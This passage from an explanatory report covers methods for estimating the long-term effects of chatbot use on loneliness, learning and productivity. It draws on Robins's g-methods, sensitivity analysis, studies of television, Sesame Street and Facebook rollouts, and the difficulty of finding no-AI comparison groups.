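The crude comparison gives more than twice the true effect, because 80% of the people who used the chatbot in both months were lonely halfway through, compared with 20% of those who never used it. The adjusted comparison gives a difference of 2 points, because users scored 62 and non-users 60 among people who were lonely halfway through, and 42 and 40 among the rest. That difference is the effect of the second month alone, as in a comparison with stepwise inaction, and not the effect of both months.

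### Robins's solutions

The epidemiologist James Robins addressed a similar problem in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (1986), which reanalysed the deaths of copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic. Workers who fell ill tended to leave, which ended their exposure, so those with the longest exposure were the ones healthy enough to stay. Robins found that arsenic raised deaths from lung cancer and from all causes, which standard methods had failed to detect. Long-term chatbot users could be a similarly selected group if people who feel worse after using a chatbot tend to delete it.

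His method, the g-formula, calculates the average outcome for a chosen history by following events in the order in which they happen. For two months it is:

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = Σ E[Y | a₁, a₂, l] × P(l | a₁)

Here a₁ and a₂ are use in months 1 and 2, l is loneliness after month 1, and the sum runs over its two values, lonely and not lonely. The first factor is the average final score among people with that use and loneliness. The second is the share of people with that first-month use who had that loneliness value. The formula gives 62 × 0.6 + 42 × 0.4 = 54 for use in both months and 60 × 0.4 + 40 × 0.6 = 48 for no use. It gets the effect right because it lets the share of lonely people differ between the two histories, whereas ordinary adjustment holds that share fixed.

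Over a year of monthly surveys, even a yes-or-no measure of loneliness can take thousands of paths. UC Davis' *G-Methods for Time-Varying Treatments* (2026), course notes on Hernán and Robins's textbook, describes the usual way to handle this. Researchers model how each month's loneliness depends on what came before, use the models to simulate many people under each history, and average the predicted outcomes.

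Robins and colleagues' paper from 2000 takes a different route. A marginal structural model is an equation for the average outcome if everyone followed a given history, for example:

average final loneliness = β₀ + β₁ × months of use

(This equation assumes that only the total matters. In the invented data, using the chatbot only in month 1 leads to an average of 52, and using it only in month 2 leads to 50, so a more careful model would separate the two.) Fitting the equation to the raw data would give a confounded β₁. Robins and colleagues therefore first give each person a weight:

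weight = Π P(Aₖ | earlier use) / P(Aₖ | earlier use, measurements so far)

Aₖ is what the person did in month k, and Π means multiplying the fractions for all the months. The bottom of each fraction is the probability that someone with this person's history and measurements would do what they did. The top is the probability given only their past use, which keeps the weights from becoming needlessly large. People who did something unusual for their circumstances get large weights because they represent similar people who did the usual thing.

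In the example, month 1 contributes a factor of 1 for everyone, because a coin toss decided who used the chatbot. Of the 1,000 people who used it in month 1, 60% used it again in month 2. Among those who were lonely after month 1, 80% continued, so each person who continued gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Among the others, 30% continued, so each gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. The 480 lonely people who continued count as 360, and the 120 others count as 240. This makes 60% of the weighted group lonely after month 1, the same share as if everybody had continued, and the average score is 54. The same calculation for people who never used the chatbot gives 48, so weighting recovers the true effect of 6.

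Weighting can reverse a result in real data. Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, followed 2,178 men with HIV, of whom 1,296 started taking zidovudine, an early HIV drug. Men on the drug died at 3.6 times the rate of men not on it. Adjusting for the men's health at the start of the study reduced the ratio to 2.3. After weighting for how their health changed during the study, which had influenced who started treatment and when, the ratio was 0.7 (plausible range 0.6 to 1.0), so the drug now appeared to reduce the death rate.

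### What the weights depend on

Both methods assume no unmeasured confounding at each step. Among people with the same recorded history, whether someone uses the chatbot this month must be unrelated to anything unrecorded that also affects the outcome. This holds in the invented example, where only earlier use and loneliness influence the choice in month 2. In real life, an unrecorded break-up, new job or friend moving away could affect both chatbot use and the outcome. Hernán and Robins say that researchers can never be certain they have measured enough.

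Sometimes researchers can use the same data to estimate the effect of one pattern of use but not another. Suppose that a counsellor recommends a chatbot and also gets people to answer a loneliness questionnaire more frankly, without changing how lonely they are, and nobody records the appointment. In a comparable medical example, Hernán and Robins show that researchers could still estimate the effect of always using the treatment compared with never using it. But they could not estimate the effect of a rule such as "use it only in months when you report being lonely", because an unrecorded cause of use also affects the reports. A therapist may want to test exactly that rule.

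Every history under comparison must also be possible for every kind of person. Robins and colleagues warn against weighting in studies of factory workers exposed to a chemical, because nobody who is off work can be exposed. They also give a numerical example in which one group never gets the treatment, and weighting gives a difference of 24 percentage points when the true difference is 32. The same problem arises if a school takes the chatbot away from every pupil whose marks fall below 50, because no low-scoring users are left to represent the low-scoring pupils. If a few of these pupils do keep the chatbot, weighting works in principle, but each may have such a large weight that the result depends on a handful of children. Researchers often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but adds a little bias.

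The statistical models have to be right too. The g-formula needs correct models of loneliness in each month and of the final outcome, and weighting needs a correct model of who uses the chatbot when. UC Davis describes combined methods that give the right answer in large samples if either set of models is correct. Comparing results from several methods is also a useful check, but it can't reveal a confounder that they all omit.

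All of this requires repeated measurements of mood, which chatbot logs alone don't contain. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a model could estimate a person's score on a psychological scale from what they write, though they warn that such estimates can be poor without careful validation. The logs would also have no text from the months when a person didn't use the chatbot, and the comparison needs mood estimates for those months too.

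### A year of surveys

Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), participants reported each time how often they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, such as for company or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so at least once.

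Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated over the same interval. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore firmer than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. Dunn offers an explanation for the difference in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She expects chatbots to have subtle effects that would change how isolated people feel before changing their more stable sense of being connected to others. This is plausible, but the study measured isolation with a single question. One answer is a noisy measure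 of how lonely someone usually is, so adjusting for it leaves some confounding. Folk and Dunn also urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

### Lonely people and lonely months

Psychologists often analyse surveys like these with a cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each variable from the previous values of both:

loneliness now = a × loneliness last time + b × chatbot use last time

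chatbot use now = c × chatbot use last time + d × loneliness last time

A positive b looks like evidence that chatbots increase loneliness, and a positive d looks like evidence that loneliness increases chatbot use. Replication Index's *Why Most Cross-Lagged Models Are False* (2020) notes that researchers kept using this method after critics challenged it in 1980.

The main trouble with a cross-lagged model is that some people are lonelier than others for years at a time. Imagine that frequent chatbot users average 60 on a loneliness scale and rare users average 40, that the chatbot affects neither group, and that each person's score is randomly 10 points above or below their own average at each survey. Suppose a frequent user and a rare user both score 50 today. The frequent user is less lonely than usual, and the rare user is lonelier than usual. Four months later, we should expect them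 to score 60 and 40. Because they started with the same score, the model would treat the 20-point gap as an effect of the chatbot.

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, used simulations to show how stable differences between people produce such spurious results. These differences can make the model wrong about whether an effect exists, which of the two effects is stronger, and even whether an effect is positive or negative. Their alternative gives each person their own long-run level and looks at departures from it. It tests whether someone who used a chatbot more than usual was lonelier than usual at the next survey. In the invented case, they were not. Lucas (2023) took the criticism further in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*.

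Comparing people with their own average removes confounding by stable traits, but not by events that come and go. Folk and Dunn partly addressed this by asking about several major life events, including break-ups and moves, but a questionnaire is less likely to pick up a friendship or marriage that is slowly getting worse.

Four-month gaps between surveys are also a problem if the influence works faster. A bad week could lead to more chatbot use, which could lead to a worse week, all before the next survey. The surveys would then show that use had risen and mood had worsened, but not which changed first. If the effect of a conversation wears off within days, they might not show it at all.

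Models that remove stable differences between people can also miss cumulative influence. Suppose that two years of chatbot use before the first survey left someone permanently 10 points lonelier. Those 10 points are now part of the person's long-run level, so the model removes them too. It can detect whether a month of unusually heavy use comes before an unusually lonely one, but a person whose use is heavy and steady contributes almost nothing to the estimate, however much the chatbot has changed them.

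People also drop out of long studies, and of Folk and Dunn's 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys. Robins and colleagues treat dropping out as dependent on a person's history, and give more weight to people who stayed when similar people left. This works if the surveys recorded the reasons for leaving, but not if the people who left had become lonelier since their last survey.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

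Since no observational study can measure everything, researchers can at least calculate how much confounding it would take to explain a result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, propose a single number for this, the E-value. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Suppose that after all adjustments, frequent chatbot users are 1.5 times as likely as other people to be lonely a year later. The E-value is 1.5 + √(1.5 × 0.5), or about 2.4. If chatbots had no effect, a hidden confounder could produce the whole result only if it were linked to both frequent use and loneliness by a risk ratio of about 2.4 each, beyond what the analysis already adjusts for. One link can be weaker if the other is stronger. A confounder that doubled the risk of loneliness would have to be three times as common among frequent users.

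A confounder that strong could explain the result, but it might not. Suppose 24% of frequent users had recently been through a break-up, compared with 10% of other people, and break-ups multiplied the risk of loneliness by 2.4. This would create a risk ratio of only about 1.17. For links of 2.4 to produce a risk ratio of 1.5, practically every frequent user would need to have the hidden trait, compared with about 42% of everyone else. The E-value is therefore a worst-case figure, and a rare event would have to be much more strongly linked to use or loneliness to produce the same risk ratio.

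VanderWeele and Ding also recommend an E-value for the end of the plausible range nearest to no effect. If the range around 1.5 ran from 1.1 to 2.0, that second E-value would be about 1.4, so fairly weak confounding would be enough to make the result compatible with no effect. Small effects have small E-values however many people take part. By VanderWeele and Ding's approximate conversion, a difference of 0.10 SD has an E-value of about 1.4. Effects of that size will be hard to establish with observational studies, though a small E-value is not evidence that the effect is absent.

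Whether 2.4 is reassuring depends on what the study has already measured. VanderWeele and Ding consider it uncommon in medicine and social science for a variable to affect both exposure and outcome two- or threefold. But people use companion chatbots partly because they are lonely, and earlier loneliness is probably one of the best predictors of later loneliness. If a study had not measured earlier loneliness, an E-value of 2.4 would not be very reassuring. This kind of confounding can overcome even a higher E-value. In the zidovudine study, accounting for the men's health reversed the crude association, even though its ratio of 3.6 has an E-value of about 4.2 by VanderWeele and Ding's conversion for common outcomes.

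## What did research on television and social media learn about long-term influence?

Researchers who studied television and social media faced the same difficulty as those who now study chatbots. People chose how much to use, and any harm might take years to appear. The most convincing studies look for cases where a medium reached some people earlier than others for reasons unrelated to the people themselves, instead of trying to measure and adjust for everything behind those choices.

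### Cities that got television late

Most American cities got their first television station between the early 1940s and the mid-1950s. World War II delayed many of these stations, and from September 1948 to April 1952 the regulator froze new licences because nearby stations were interfering with each other. So a child born in 1948 might have had television from birth or none before starting school, depending on the city.

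For *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007) used the test scores of more than 300,000 pupils who were in grades 6, 9 and 12 in 1965. Their reasoning works like this for two cities:

| Grade in 1965 | Year of birth | City with television from 1948 | City with television from 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1948 | Television from birth | Television from age 6 |
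| 9 | 1951 | Television from birth | Television from age 3 |
| 6 | 1954 | Television from birth | Television from birth |

If early viewing harms children, the twelfth-graders in the second city should do unusually well compared with the sixth-graders there, and the first city should show no such pattern. This is difference-in-differences again, with age groups in place of dates. It doesn't matter if one city has better schools, as long as they are better for all three grades.

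Not every household that could receive a station owned a television, so Gentzkow and Shapiro also estimated how many years of television a typical child had at home between the ages of two and six. If 10% of a county's households owned a set when the child was two, and the share rose by one percentage point a year to 14%, the child's expected exposure was 0.6 years. Because families who bought sets early probably differed from families who waited, the researchers used only the part of exposure that they could predict from the date of the first broadcast.

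The study estimated that each extra year of preschool television raised average adolescent test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations (SD), which is too small to distinguish from zero. It ruled out a loss of more than about 0.03 SD a year. The estimates were higher for reading (0.06 SD) and general knowledge (0.07 SD), and slightly negative for maths.

The study compares starting television as a toddler with starting at about six, not with a childhood without television, because by 1960 the late cities had largely caught up and nearly all of these pupils watched it later in childhood. The comparison assumes that nothing else changed for some age groups in the late cities but not in the early ones. The early cities were much larger and richer. The researchers adjusted for this and found no sign that the remaining differences in timing were related to family background.

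They also tried the usual method, comparing pupils who said they watched a lot of television with those who said they watched little. Television seemed to raise scores when they adjusted for family background but not wealth, and to lower them when they adjusted for wealth but not background. Both results were statistically significant, so a researcher using this survey could have published either one.

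### What the children would otherwise have done

An hour of television replaces an hour of something else. In 1959 researchers compared two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had television. First-graders in the town with television watched for about an hour and 40 minutes a day. Compared with first-graders in the other town, they spent 35 minutes less on radio, 33 less on play, 20 less on reading and films, and 13 less on sleep. These reductions total 101 minutes, about equal to the viewing time.

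Whether that exchange is good for a child depends on what the child gives up. Gentzkow and Shapiro used family background to predict how much each pupil's parents had read to them. For children near the bottom of this scale, a year of television raised scores by about 0.09 SD, though this figure is uncertain. For those near the top, the estimate was slightly negative and could easily be due to chance. Television probably taught some English to children who heard little of it at home, and it may have taken time away from being read to for others.

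The effect can turn clearly negative when the programmes are worse or the alternatives better. Hernæs, Markussen and Røed (2019), in *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion*, studied the uneven spread of cable television across Norway. More exposure to commercial channels during childhood lowered boys' cognitive ability and their chance of finishing high school, apparently because light entertainment replaced more stimulating activities. The estimated loss was largest for boys from educated families. The American and Norwegian results are compatible, since television's effect depends on what is on and what it replaces.

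### Sesame Street

When *Sesame Street* began in November 1969, about a third of Americans could not receive it. Many of its stations broadcast on UHF, which had a shorter range, and only 54% of households with a television could receive UHF. *Early Childhood Education by Television* (Kearney and Levine, 2019) compared children young enough to see the programme before starting school with slightly older children, in counties with good and bad reception.

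The earlier version of the study, Kearney and Levine's *Early Childhood Education by MOOC* (2016), reports that about 83% of households could get the programme in a typical county with strong reception, compared with 55% in one with weak reception. A difference of 30 percentage points, roughly the size of that gap, raised the share of children in the right school grade for their age by 3.2 percentage points. About 20% of children were behind, so this gain reduced the number behind by 16%. The effect was larger for boys and in poorer counties.

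These figures cover all children who could have watched, whether or not they did. If the effect grew in proportion to reception, going from no reception to perfect reception would halve the number of children who were behind. That is a lot to expect from an hour of television a day, and Kearney and Levine warn that such a large change lies outside their data.

In 1970, only 9% of three-year-olds and 19% of four-year-olds attended preschool, so *Sesame Street* seldom replaced it. The popular alternatives on television included cartoons such as *Looney Tunes*. In an interview for AEA's *Learning from Sesame Street* (2019), Kearney doubted that any single programme could have as large an effect today, mainly because none would have as large a share of the audience. The same programme might also do less for children who already spend their mornings at a good nursery.

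The gain in school progress led to no clear improvement later. Kearney and Levine found no effect on how far people went in school, and their estimates for jobs and wages were small and uncertain. In a separate survey, they found no effect on test scores at the end of high school, where they could have detected a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations between counties with weak and strong reception. Perhaps children in counties with weak reception caught up by learning their letters a year later.

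But an influence that fades from one outcome may last in another. In *Casting roles, casting votes*, Duquennois and Zeng applied the same comparison to adults decades later. *Sesame Street* had an unusually diverse cast for 1969, and people who had been the right age to watch it in counties with good reception were 4.2 percentage points more likely to vote and showed less racial bias on a psychological test. School records would not have shown either difference. The bias result is weaker evidence because the test-takers were volunteers who had found the test online.

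A randomised trial had been possible at the start, but only just. In the first year, the testing organisation ETS encouraged randomly chosen families to watch. So many of the other families watched as well that the comparison was useless. The next year ETS went to two cities where poor families could not get the programme, and gave cable or a UHF converter to a random selection of them. Their children gained 0.36 SD on a vocabulary test relative to the rest. (ETS also urged these families to watch, which may have helped by itself.)

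### Facebook, one college at a time

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until anyone could join in September 2006. Before then, a college student needed an email address from a college Facebook had reached. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) matched the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges with about 430,000 responses to a student health survey.

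At colleges that gained access to Facebook, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations more than at colleges whose access had not changed (plausible range 0.02 to 0.15). The researchers estimate that this is equivalent to a two-percentage-point increase in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. More selective colleges got Facebook first, but students' mental health had followed similar trends at the early and late colleges before it arrived.

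The survey did not ask who used Facebook, so the result doesn't depend on anybody's memory of how much time they spent online. The estimate also includes any effect on students who never joined but whose friends did. About 85% of students had an account, so the others can't have contributed much to the effect unless each of them suffered a great deal.

The harm seems to have grown with exposure over the two and a half years that the researchers could measure, though they saw this growth with the newer methods for staggered adoption and not with the older regression. They also calculate that Facebook could explain about 24% of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019. This figure is a rough guess because it assumes that Facebook affected people in 2019 as it had in 2005 and that the effect does not accumulate, which their own results give some reason to doubt.

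### Giving it up for a few weeks

The other approach is the deactivation experiment, which Zhao and colleagues later borrowed for AI assistants. Hunt Allcott and three other economists ran a well-known one with Facebook users, published in 2020. People who left Facebook for four weeks improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an index of well-being. Braghieri and colleagues note that everyone in the main sample used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and had agreed to leave it for a month in exchange for $102, so the most attached users were probably missing.

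Allcott and colleagues (2025) report two much larger experiments from the weeks before the 2020 American election, one on Facebook and one on Instagram. In each, one group left the platform for six weeks, and the comparison group left for only the first week. A combined index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. Reason (2025), an American magazine, points out that the Instagram effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

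*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a third experiment, run in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults whose phones recorded their use of social media and a few other apps. For three weeks, some of them earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. They used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the comparison group, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using them for 12 minutes a day less, or 8%.

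So about a fifth of the reduction continued after the payments ended. The economists call this habit formation, meaning that using something now makes people use more of it later. A person's current use is therefore partly a result of their past use. Someone who has scrolled for five years would make different choices tonight from someone who never began, even if both had started with the same tastes.

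| Comparison | Difference in well-being or mental health |
|---|---|
| Four weeks without Facebook, against normal use | 0.09 SD better |
| Six weeks without Facebook, against one week | 0.06 SD better |
| Six weeks without Instagram, against one week | 0.04 SD better |
| Three weeks of paid reductions, against normal use | 0.09 SD better |
| Colleges with Facebook, against colleges still without it | 0.085 SD worse |

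The figures are very similar, but they come from different indexes and measure different effects. A student who leaves Facebook for a month while her friends stay may miss their invitations, whereas students at a college that Facebook had not yet reached still invited each other by phone or in person. Her month off can therefore make Facebook look better than it was for the college as a whole (leaving alone can be worse than nobody having joined, which is part of the problem of universal use). On the other hand, she may enjoy the novelty of the break, which students who never had Facebook could not, and this would make Facebook look worse.

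Studies of a medium's staged arrival better show how it affected a community over several years, while studies where people stop using it are more useful to someone deciding whether to quit next month. Neither kind shows what ten years of Facebook did, because the college study covers only two and a half years. By then, hardly anyone was left to serve as a comparison.

### The dispute over teenagers

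None of these experiments involved children, but the fiercest argument is about them. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, examined surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers. They worried that researchers with so much data could find whatever result they were looking for. The television survey shows that this can happen.

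Their solution was specification-curve analysis, in which the researcher runs every defensible version of the analysis and arranges the results from most negative to most positive. With four measures of well-being, three of screen use and five optional control variables, there are 4 × 3 × 2⁵ = 384 analyses. Orben and Przybylski ran tens of thousands. The typical association between technology use and well-being was negative but tiny, about the same size as the association between eating potatoes and well-being. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being.

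In *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020), Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues argued in response that the analyses had averaged social media with television and other screens, and girls with boys, which obscured the harm they most expected to find, among girls using social media. They also objected to adjusting for things that social media might itself damage, such as a girl's relationship with her parents. When Twenge, Haidt and others later ran specification curves on some of the same data, they found a considerably stronger link for girls and social media. A specification curve stops researchers from picking one convenient analysis, but its results still depend on which analyses they include.

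The 0.4% is also consistent with a large difference in risk for a small minority. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 teenagers, 40 are very heavy users. Eight of the 40 are depressed (20%), compared with 96 of the other 960 (10%). Heavy users have double the risk, yet heavy use explains only about 0.4% of the variation in who is depressed. A parent of one of the 40 has good reason to worry. But even if heavy use caused the whole difference, it would account for only four of the 104 cases, so it could not be the main reason why teenagers are depressed.

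Poor measurement probably also makes the association look weaker. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry et al., 2021) found a correlation of only about 0.38 between what people reported and what their devices recorded. If the errors are random, a true correlation of 0.17 between use and well-being will show up as roughly 0.06, and the share of variation explained will drop from about 3% to 0.4%. But the errors may not be random, and if unhappy teenagers overestimate their use, self-reports will exaggerate the link.

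Haidt's most important argument is that comparing teenagers with each other misses harm that falls on all of them. If phones have emptied the local park, a boy without a phone has nobody to play with either, and he will look no better off than his classmates. The Facebook study is the best evidence for an effect on whole groups, but it covers college students and a much simpler version of Facebook. Sceptics can reply that a harm shared by everyone is very hard to separate from the effects of anything else that changed in the same years. They can also point out that the associations are small even before adjusting for confounding, and that unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones for comfort.

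Recent studies have not settled whether heavier social media use harms young people's mental health over time. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata et al., 2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children for three years from the age of nine or ten. When a child used social media more than was usual for that child, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but higher-than-usual symptoms did not predict heavier use a year later. A University of Manchester team led by Qiqi Cheng followed about 25,000 English pupils in their early teens, also separating changes within each pupil from differences between pupils, and found no evidence that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression the following year. Both studies relied on self-reported use, and their methods could miss lasting harm done before the first survey.

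Allcott and colleagues found that the benefit of leaving Instagram came from women under 25, as Haidt and Twenge would predict, but the benefit of leaving Facebook came from people over 35. These results were exploratory, and the finding about young women may not apply to thirteen-year-olds. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* cites a study in which the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some teenagers, negative for others and close to zero for the rest. It seems most likely that social media does a small amount of harm on average and much more to a minority, though the evidence for the greater harm to a minority is mostly correlational.

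### From feeds to chatbots

The paper on accumulative risks uses social media as a guide to what researchers should measure, without assuming that chatbots will have the same effects. One lesson is that every post in a feed can be acceptable while the feed as a whole shows a girl only thinner girls. Another is that a user's next question to a chatbot may partly reflect the chatbot's previous answers. The paper also warns that looking for harmed subgroups can produce false findings unless researchers plan the comparison well.

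A chatbot differs from a feed in ways that could make its influence stronger. A feed mostly selects from what other people have posted, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer to the objection the user has just made. Users tell a chatbot what they fear or want, which on a feed has to be inferred from clicks. If memory is on, a chatbot's mistaken impression of a user can carry over from one week to the next, and from advice about work to advice about a marriage. The paper calls the combined result "feedback-loop tightening" and presents it as a hypothesis. Nobody has compared the size of the effects.

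Conversations with an AI are also harder for outsiders to study than public social media posts, because usually only the user and the company can see them. If researchers could get access to the company's logs, they could at least measure use far more accurately than by relying on teenagers' memories.

Displacement will be harder to study with chatbots than with television. Television took time from a fairly short list of activities, and the Canadian researchers could account for nearly every minute. One person may use a chatbot instead of a search engine in the morning, a colleague at lunch and a friend at night. The effect could be good in the first case and bad in the last, and total hours of use would not separate the two.

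Researchers also mostly can't compare places that got chatbots early with places that got them late, because OpenAI released ChatGPT to much of the world on the same day. But a company could introduce memory in some regions a year before others, or vary only how the chatbot uses it, and compare the users. This would show what memory adds over that year, but not the effect of having a chatbot at all, because both groups would have one throughout.

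## What can serve as a baseline when almost everyone uses AI?

A no-AI baseline needs people who don't use AI, and they are becoming hard to find. Researchers can ask a comparison group not to use it, but some members will anyway, and people who depend on it may refuse to take part. Even those who comply live among classmates, teachers and friends who use AI, so researchers can't learn from them what would have happened if AI had never arrived.

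### Comparison groups that use AI anyway

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 84% of the people offered an AI assistant used it. The researchers estimated that 13% of the comparison group had used an outside AI, based on signs such as a sudden jump in the length of an answer after someone had left the web page. The trial therefore compared 84% use with 13% use, which probably made the effect of having AI look smaller than it was.

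Researchers can't rely on people to say whether they cheated by using AI. Rismanchian and colleagues cite a study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those who showed clear signs of AI use denied it.

Stricter supervision can keep a comparison group from using AI, at least for an hour. Contractor and Reyes found almost no AI use in the comparison group in their supervised labs, where students also had to put their phones away, but nobody can supervise students like this for a year. Strict rules can also make the comparison less realistic. For *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers blocked AI sites for the web search group and switched off the AI-written answers in Google's search results. They accept that students don't normally search this way. The other group had ChatGPT but no search engine, so the trial compared using only a chatbot to using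 web search as it was a few years ago.

Contamination of this kind, grouped with spillover, is one of nine problems that Paskov and colleagues drew from their interviews. The others are deciding what the comparison group may use, unrealistic tasks, unrepresentative participants, uneven skill with AI, models that change during a study, participants' expectations, secrecy about methods, and results that soon go out of date. Paskov and colleagues think only the problem of changing models is specific to AI of this kind. The rest also occur in ordinary trials, but the usual remedies for several of them, including contamination, no longer work well enough.

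The experts suggested giving participants restricted laptops, or offering an amnesty after the study so that people can admit to cheating and researchers can exclude their data. An amnesty measures contamination well, but excluding those who confess can unbalance the groups, as exclusions did in the first fractions experiment.

### People who won't work without it

METR, which tests what AI systems can do, ran into the other difficulty. In its first trial, in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. It began a second trial that August, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI.

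This time, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (plausible range 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call the data unreliable, mainly because more programmers were declining to take part rather than do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

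Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it saves 25% overall. If the programmer keeps three of those five out of the trial, the measured saving on the remaining seven tasks is 14%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. This seems right, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which would have put some people off regardless of what they thought of AI. The first trial had some of the same problem. One of its programmers wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had held back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI.

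METR's post lists six alternatives, including shorter and better-paid experiments, records of ordinary work, and fixed tasks that participants can't choose. It also discusses assigning each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but more of them would refuse to join. Even more would refuse to join a trial of cumulative influence, because it would have to ask them to give up AI for months.

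### A product that its users wish did not exist

Finding people who will give up AI would still leave the problem of spillover. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured something similar for social media in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked users of TikTok or Instagram to put a price on four weeks without it, with real money at stake. The answers depended heavily on who else would leave:

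| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Student wants $55 | Student wants $47 |
| The student, after the other participants have been asked to leave for pay | Student wants $39 | Student wants $37 |
| All participants at the university, including the student | Student would pay $24 | Student would pay $6 |

These figures are averages; 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid to have everyone leave. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, even though they would prefer that it did not exist. Students' most common reason for staying was fear of missing out. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) reports that the average payment to remove TikTok rises to $43 when students who did not use it are included.

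The paper's formula for the difference is:

value of using the product while others use it = value of the product existing − well-being of a non-user while others use it

If a world without TikTok counts as zero, having it when everyone else does is worth −$24, and being without it when everyone else has it is worth −$79. Having TikTok is therefore worth $55 to a person when everyone else has it, even though that person would be better off if nobody did. A deactivation experiment, like the one in the first row of the table, compares users with people who are without the product while others still have it.

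The students might have disliked technology companies or other people's phone habits. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, and students wanted to be paid for everyone to lose them. A more serious weakness is that the mass departure would happen only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of this at about 45%. But those who thought it more likely were keener to get rid of the platform. Only about half of the people who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, so the figures may not hold for students in general.

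Bursztyn and colleagues did not study AI, but a similar trap could exist where students compete, for example if AI-polished essays raise the standard everyone has to meet. Such a trap seems less likely for someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals.

### One pupil, one class or no AI at all

Lena, an invented pupil, is in a class where everyone uses a chatbot for homework. Her score on a supervised exam might be:

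| Situation | Lena's score | Effect of AI by this comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses AI, including Lena | 64 | |
| Lena alone gives it up | 65 | −1 |
| Her whole class gives it up | 69 | −5 |
| AI never arrived | 71 | −7 |

If Lena gives up AI but her classmates don't, she benefits only a little. Her friends no longer work through problems with her, and her teacher sees perfect homework from the class and moves on too quickly. If the whole class stops, her friends work with her again and the teacher can see what the pupils don't understand. If AI had never arrived, the pupils would also have had more practice in earlier years. These three scenarios could rank differently in another school. If AI saves teachers hours of marking and they spend the time helping pupils, a world without AI might be worse for Lena than being the only one to give it up.

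All three effects are real, but they matter for different decisions. Lena's parents need to know the first, a head teacher considering a ban needs to know the second, and a historian or a legislator may want to know the third. Most trials that assign individuals come closest to measuring the first. Strömberg and colleagues' comparison of Chinese pupils with and without AI also comes closest to the first, though they checked whether non-users' scores varied with the share of AI users in their class.

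In *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026) define an effect closer to the third. On an online platform where people and AI accounts influence each other, it is the difference between the people's average outcome if every account receives some treatment and their average outcome if none does. The paper's method uses groups with different amounts of exposure to estimate how influence spreads, then projects the outcomes for these two cases. It needs a good estimate of how likely each account is to be human, and a correct model of how accounts affect each other. The researchers tested it only on a simulated platform, where they could calculate the right answer.

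### Assigning whole classes

To estimate the effect of a class giving up AI, researchers can randomly assign whole classes or schools, so that a pupil's friends and teacher change along with the pupil. This works if AI use in one class doesn't affect another, so assigning schools is usually safer than assigning classes that share a teacher or a playground. The comparison classes must also do without AI altogether, not merely lack one product, as in the Maryland trial.

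Assigning whole classes instead of individual pupils makes the result much less precise, because pupils in the same class resemble each other. If 40 classes of 25 take part and a fifth of the variation in scores lies between classes, the usual correction divides the number of pupils by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.2 = 5.8. The 1,000 pupils then provide about as much information as 172 pupils assigned individually.

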